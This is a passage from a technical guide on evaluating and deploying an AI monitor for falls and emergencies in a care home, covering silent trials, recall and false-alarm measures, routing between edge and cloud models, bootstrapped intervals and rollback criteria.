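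Recall is harder to measure, because somebody has to find out what happened in the rooms. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical accuracy, but far fewer checked the system's outputs against what had happened on site. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, calls the lack of formal guidelines "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

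Staff who keep working as before can supply some of the missing evidence. In the mine trial of Wu and colleagues, the system alone found 64 of the 96 confirmed violations, people alone found 7, and both found 25. The system found 25 of the 32 violations that people noticed, or 78% (95% interval about 60% to 91%). This is probably higher than its true recall, because violations that people notice on a screen tend to be easier to detect. A care home can make the same calculation with falls that carers discover on their rounds.

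The trial also has to be long enough to include falls. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (2026) cites an estimate that recording 100 real falls takes about 100,000 days of monitoring one person. At that rate, a 64-room home would need more than four years to record that many. The care home is assumed to have two emergencies a day, which is about 30 times that rate and would produce 100 in 50 days. A builder should calculate the trial's length from the home's own incident records.

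A silent trial also creates an ethical problem, because a resident could lie on the floor while a correct alert is logged but not shown to staff. One solution is to send every hidden alert to an on-call reviewer after 15 minutes. If the clip shows a fall and no carer has reached the room, the reviewer phones the staff. The trial can still compare the system with current practice over those 15 minutes.

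### Launching with a comparison group

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a launch that a care home could copy. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced a language model that checks patients' records for errors and shows a red alert for serious ones. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen.

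In the first month, comparison with the silent half showed that clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer visits with an unresolved red alert than clinicians without it. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so the problem was that clinicians weren't acting on them. Coaching then substantially reduced the number of unresolved alerts. Penda's staff also watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had become slow because many more calls were running at once. No test before the launch had shown this. A silent trial in every room at the same time would put a realistic load on the cloud service and might reveal such a problem earlier.

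Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The share of patients who said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Measures to report together

| Measure | How to count it |
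|---|---|
| Event recall within the time limit | Events for which a person received an alert in time, divided by all events, including those with no clip |
| False alarms per day | Alerts without an event, for the whole home |
| Delay percentiles | Median, 95th and 99th percentile of the time from the start of an event to the alert |
| Escalation rate | Share of clips sent to the cloud, for all clips and for known events |
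| Abstention rate | Share of clips left undecided, for all clips and for known events |
| Staff minutes | Time spent each day on alerts, reviews and faults |

All six measures should come from the same run with the same thresholds. Otherwise, a supplier could quote recall at a sensitive setting and false alarms at a strict one. A system can also improve one measure while making another worse. For example, waiting for a second clip reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

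Delay percentiles should count a missed event as an infinite delay. A system that misses 10% of events then has a median delay but no finite 95th percentile, because more than 5% of events never lead to an alert. If the builder calculated percentiles only for detected events, the system could seem faster by missing the events it would have been slow to detect.

When a test doesn't include the review queue, the builder can report the lowest reviewer success rate at which the policy would still meet its target, as Chatrath and colleagues do. To reach 85% event recall with the earlier router, which abstained on 70% of emergencies and alerted on 29%, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the abstained emergencies in time.

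### Windows and continuous streams

Developers usually test a fall detector on short windows of data, some cut around a known fall and others from ordinary activity, but a detector in use has to find the fall in a continuous stream. In *costream*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference matters, using 145 real falls by 41 people who wore a motion sensor on the lower back. Each 20-minute recording contained one fall.

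They trained five conventional classifiers and evaluated the same models both ways. For the streaming test, the software moved a window along the recording one second at a time. It gave each moment the highest score of any window that covered it, and raised an alarm when that score passed a threshold. Alarms less than 60 seconds apart counted as one. An alarm was correct if its window overlapped the period from one second before the impact to 20 seconds after it.

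A classifier called QUANT had the best average F1 score in both tests, but the best classifier differed between the tests in six of 20 configurations (four window lengths, each with five splits of the data). This was mostly because the classifiers differed in how their false alarms clustered. Another classifier, ResNet, reacted repeatedly to the same activity, so it produced about six false windows for each false alarm. The window test counted all six as errors, but a carer would have received one alert. QUANT's false windows were nearly all isolated, so its results hardly changed between the tests.

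The streaming test also measures false alarms over time. QUANT caught 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour at the default threshold, and 94% with 3.41 an hour at a much lower one. Even 0.35 an hour is 8.4 a day for each wearer, or about 540 a day for 64 residents. The rate in ordinary life could be quite different, because every recording comes from the minutes around a fall.

Aderinola and colleagues measure delay from the start of the detected window, but an alarm can't sound until the window has ended. With a 30-second window, the real delay is therefore at least 30 seconds longer than the reported one. Scoring rules can also affect how classifiers rank. When the team accepted detections that began longer before the impact, F1 changed in 12 of 100 cases, by up to 0.065, about the gap between neighbouring classifiers. A builder should therefore set these scoring rules before comparing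 models.

### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers who study abstention often summarise a system with a risk-coverage curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk as its average error on those inputs. As the confidence threshold for answering rises, coverage falls, and risk also falls if the confidence signal is useful. The area under the curve summarises it as a single number, with lower values being better.

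That number is an average over every possible coverage. Franc and colleagues explain that it estimates the performance of a system whose coverage is picked at random. The risk at 30% coverage is irrelevant to a care home that escalates 5% of its clips.

A more serious problem, as with AUROC, is that the edge model's false alarms far outnumber its missed emergencies (80 a day against 0.2). Suppose one signal sends 400 clips a day to the cloud, including all 80 false alarms but none of the missed emergencies. A second signal also sends 400, including every missed emergency and all but one of the false alarms. The first leaves 0.2 errors a day among the 7,600 accepted clips, and the second leaves one. The first signal therefore looks five times as good on the curve, even though residents whose emergencies the edge model missed still get no help.

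*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that a few confident errors can distort the usual area, and proposes a replacement called AUGRC. It averages the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong:

AUGRC = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²,

where a is the model's accuracy and A is the AUROC of its confidence for detecting its own errors. The replacement is easier to interpret but still counts all errors equally. A perfect signal would give the care home's edge model an AUGRC of 0.00005. A signal that found every false alarm but ranked every missed emergency as a safe answer would score 0.000075. A signal with an ordinary AUROC of 0.9 would score about 0.001 and look far worse, even if it found most of the missed emergencies.

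The builder should plot the share of events missed against a burden on the home, such as false alarms per day or cloud calls. The builder should then mark the setting that the home intends to use and compare systems at that setting.

### Whether acting on an alarm is worthwhile

A monitor can detect trouble well and still raise alarms that aren't worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues tested this in *RESCUE* (October 2026) with monitors that raise an alarm when a simulated robot arm seems to be failing at its task. The main response to an alarm was to stop, reset the scene and start again.

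They evaluated five monitors in one to four settings each, which gave 15 combinations. Each combination had to pass five tests of detection and timing:

- Three measured how well the monitor's scores separated failed runs from successful ones, over the whole run, in an early part of it and before step 100.
- One combined detection with speed.
- One checked whether alarms came while the robot could still succeed. To find this out, the researchers restored saved moments of each failed run and let the robot continue from there several times.

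A monitor passed a test if the 95% interval for its result lay entirely on the better side of a reference value. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests.

The researchers then compared the cost of acting on the alarms with the cost of never intervening. They set the cost of a reset at 1 unit and the cost of time so that a typical successful run cost 0.1. To pass, a monitor had to lower the average cost per completed task, with the entire 95% interval again on the side of improvement. None of the 15 combinations passed.

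False alarms were the main reason. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that trigger an alarm, S the cost saved by stopping a failed run early, and F the extra cost of resetting a run that would have succeeded. Acting on alarms saves money only if the false-alarm rate is below

p × d × S / ((1 − p) × F).

One monitor checked for a lack of movement. In its main setting, 13.7% of runs failed, and the monitor raised an alarm on 87.9% of those. Given these rates, an S of 0.09 and an F of 1.24, its false-alarm rate had to stay below 1.0%, but it was 7.25%. Even for a detector that caught every failed run and stopped it immediately, the limit would have been only 2.0% to 3.3%.

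The detection tests were also too easy. Every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a program that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. Restricting the lack-of-movement monitor to the early part of the run cut its AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. Comparing a monitor with random alarms was also too weak a test, because one monitor still beat random alarms in all four settings after the researchers reversed its scores.

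These results do not show that monitors are useless in general. A failed run in the simulator only wasted time, so doing nothing did little harm. When failures were more common, one monitor reduced costs in three of six evaluations. A gentler response, in which the robot backed off and tried again, cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a saving in the main settings.

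Current practice in a care home, where carers make rounds and residents press call buttons, is the equivalent of never intervening. Suppose the edge model adds 80 false alerts a day and catches 90% of the emergencies that carers would otherwise reach too late. If a missed event is as bad as 1,000 false alerts, the monitor is worthwhile only when carers would otherwise reach more than about 4.4% of emergencies too late. Most homes probably exceed that figure at night, but a silent trial can measure the actual rate.

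### Three policies for the care home

The home could use its two models in at least three ways. It could alert on every clip that the edge model labels an event. It could send those clips to the cloud first and alert only if the cloud model agrees. Or it could also send the cloud the 400 most uncertain unflagged clips, which are assumed to contain half of the remaining misses.

As calculated earlier, checking flagged clips gives a recall of 85.5% and 1.6 false alarms a day if the models' errors are independent. The uncertain clips contain another 5% of events, of which the cloud model catches 95%, so recall rises to 90.3%. They also add eight false alarms a day. With the earlier costs (1,000 for a miss, 1 for a false alert, 0.05 for a cloud call and 10 for the delay to each escalated event), the policies compare as follows:

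| | Edge only | Check flagged clips | Check flagged and uncertain clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| False alarms a day | 80 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Cloud calls a day | 0 | 82 | 482 |
| Staff minutes on false alarms | 800 | 16 | 96 |
| Cost a day | 280 | 314 | 248 |

The third policy has the lowest cost, but it produces more than the six false alarms a day that the home's staff can handle. Checking only the flagged clips stays within that limit but misses one more emergency about every ten days.

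Now suppose that the cloud model repeats half of the edge model's misses and half of its false alarms. The effect depends on which falls were used to measure the cloud model's 95% recall. If it catches 95% of all falls, it misses only falls that the edge model also missed, so it never overrules a correct detection. If the 95% applies only to falls that the edge model caught, it overrules 5% of those detections, and its recall over all falls is only 90.5%.

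| | Edge only | Check flagged clips | Check flagged and uncertain clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud catches 95% of all events** | | | |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 92.5% |
| False alarms a day | 80 | 40 | 46 |
| Cost a day | 280 | 262 | 239 |
| **Cloud catches 95% of the edge model's detections** | | | |
| Recall | 90% | 85.5% | 88% |
| False alarms a day | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| Cost a day | 280 | 352 | 331 |

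In both cases, about half of the reduction in false alarms disappears. In the second, using the edge model alone becomes the cheapest choice. A home could easily make this mistake, because its recorded falls are often the ones that triggered an alert. It should measure the cloud model's recall separately on falls the edge model caught and those it missed.

The best policy also depends on the cost of a miss. If the delay to each escalated event stays at a hundredth of that cost, these are the ranges, in false alerts, in which each policy is cheapest:

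| Cloud model's errors | Edge only | Check flagged clips | Check flagged and uncertain clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Above 3,300 | Below 300 | 300 to 3,300 |
| Shared, 95% of all events | Never | Below 530 | Above 530 |
| Shared, 95% of the edge model's detections | Above 330 | Below 330 | Never |

Delay alone can change which option is best. If errors are independent and a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alerts, using only the edge model becomes the best option once the delay counts as more than 27 false alerts per event. A six-second delay is unlikely to do that much harm after a fall, but it might when a resident is choking.

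Late answers from the cloud matter more. If a tenth of cloud calls time out and the router treats them as "no event", recall falls to 77% when the home checks only flagged clips and 81% when it checks both kinds. If the router instead keeps the edge model's "event" verdict after a timeout, recall stays at about 86% and 90%, but false alarms rise to about 9 and 17 a day.

All these figures assume that carers respond to every alert in time. With the slower responses assumed earlier for 80 false alarms a day, the edge model alone has an event recall of only 68%. If carers respond to 95% of alerts in time under the other two policies, event recall is 81% and 86% with independent errors. A home that has measured its carers' response times should include them in the calculation before choosing a policy.

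### Comparisons for a fair test

A router's results mean little without some reference points. With independent errors, the care home would get these:

| Policy | Cloud calls a day | Recall | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge only | 0 | 90% | 80 |
| Cloud only | 8,000 | 95% | 160 |
| Flagged clips and 400 random ones | 482 | 86.0% | 9.6 |
| Flagged clips and 400 uncertain ones | 482 | 90.3% | 9.6 |
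| Perfect router | 79 | 99.5% | 1.6 |

Two of the policies make 482 calls each, so the difference of 4.3 percentage points between them measures what the uncertainty signal contributes. The builder should add a policy that escalates based on a simple difficulty score, such as how dark the picture is.

A perfect router calls the cloud only when the edge model is wrong and the cloud model would be right. No real router can do this, but the perfect case shows the most that better routing could gain. If the cloud model repeated half of the edge model's errors, even a perfect router would reach only 95% recall with 40 false alarms. A better routing signal could not improve on that, so the home would need a different cloud model or another sensor.

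Real routers often fall far short of this ideal. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routers on 21 datasets and 33 language models and found that several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores of 48.8 for choosing a model at random, 68.0 for always using the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect one. One router scored 61.3, so it would have looked successful in a test that compared it only with random choice, even though it did worse than the best single model.

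### Resampling people and sites

A builder can estimate the uncertainty in these measures by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample from the test data with replacement, recalculating every measure, and repeating this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results for each measure gives its 95% confidence interval.

Because one person's falls are not independent, the software should resample whole residents, each with all of their recordings. For a claim about other homes, it should resample whole homes. In the robot study, variants of the same task were similarly related. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead of single runs, the interval for one monitor's extra cost widened from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

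A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If n events come from people with m events each, and the correlation between results for the same person is ρ, the events carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 falls from 30 residents and a correlation of 0.3, that is only 81.

To compare two policies, the software should apply both to each bootstrap sample and record the difference. This removes variation that affects both equally, such as when a sample happens to include many hard-to-see falls. If the test covers only a handful of homes, the bootstrap interval will often be too narrow. If the test contained no misses, no bootstrap sample will contain any, so the builder needs the exact bounds described earlier.

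### When to stop or roll back

Before launch, *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) requires not only a successful silent trial but also acceptance criteria set in advance, named owners and a rollback procedure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria. Such plans seem rare. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire models in practice.

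Here are illustrative conditions for the policy that checks both flagged and uncertain clips:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Five known missed emergencies in a week | Restore the previous version |
| Twenty false alarms in a day | Restore the previous version |
| The daily test with a recorded fall does not ring a handset | Start extra rounds until a test succeeds |
| More than 5% of cloud calls time out in an hour | Switch to the outage thresholds |
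| The escalation or abstention rate doubles for a day | Inspect the sensors and replay the saved event clips |
| Carers answer fewer than 90% of alerts in time over a week | Add no more rooms until false alarms fall |
| A supplier changes either model | Run the new version silently first |

The first two limits allow for ordinary variation. If errors are independent, this policy misses 1.4 emergencies a week on average, and five in a week would occur by chance about once in 18 months. Twenty false alarms in a day would occur by chance about once in 15 months, or more often if false alarms come in bursts. If staff discover only half of the misses, the first limit should be lower. Managers also have to accept the average miss rate before launch. A home that would switch the system off after a single missed fall should not launch this policy, because it will probably miss one within the first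 week.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a similar procedure in hospitals, which return a model to silent testing if it breaches its limits and roll it back if the problem remains. A care home should reverse that order and restore the previous version first, because its residents would have no working monitor during the silent test. The home therefore needs to keep the previous version ready to run. On the first launch there is no previous version, so the home can only fall back on the carers' normal rounds, and it can't do that if it cuts its night rounds on launch day.

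Replaying saved event clips can reveal changes in the model but not changes in the home. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends combining fixed test cases with new, human-reviewed ones, including a random sample of the outputs that an automated check rejected. The equivalent in a home is to replay the saved clips every week and stage a few new falls every month in rooms with new residents or rearranged furniture.
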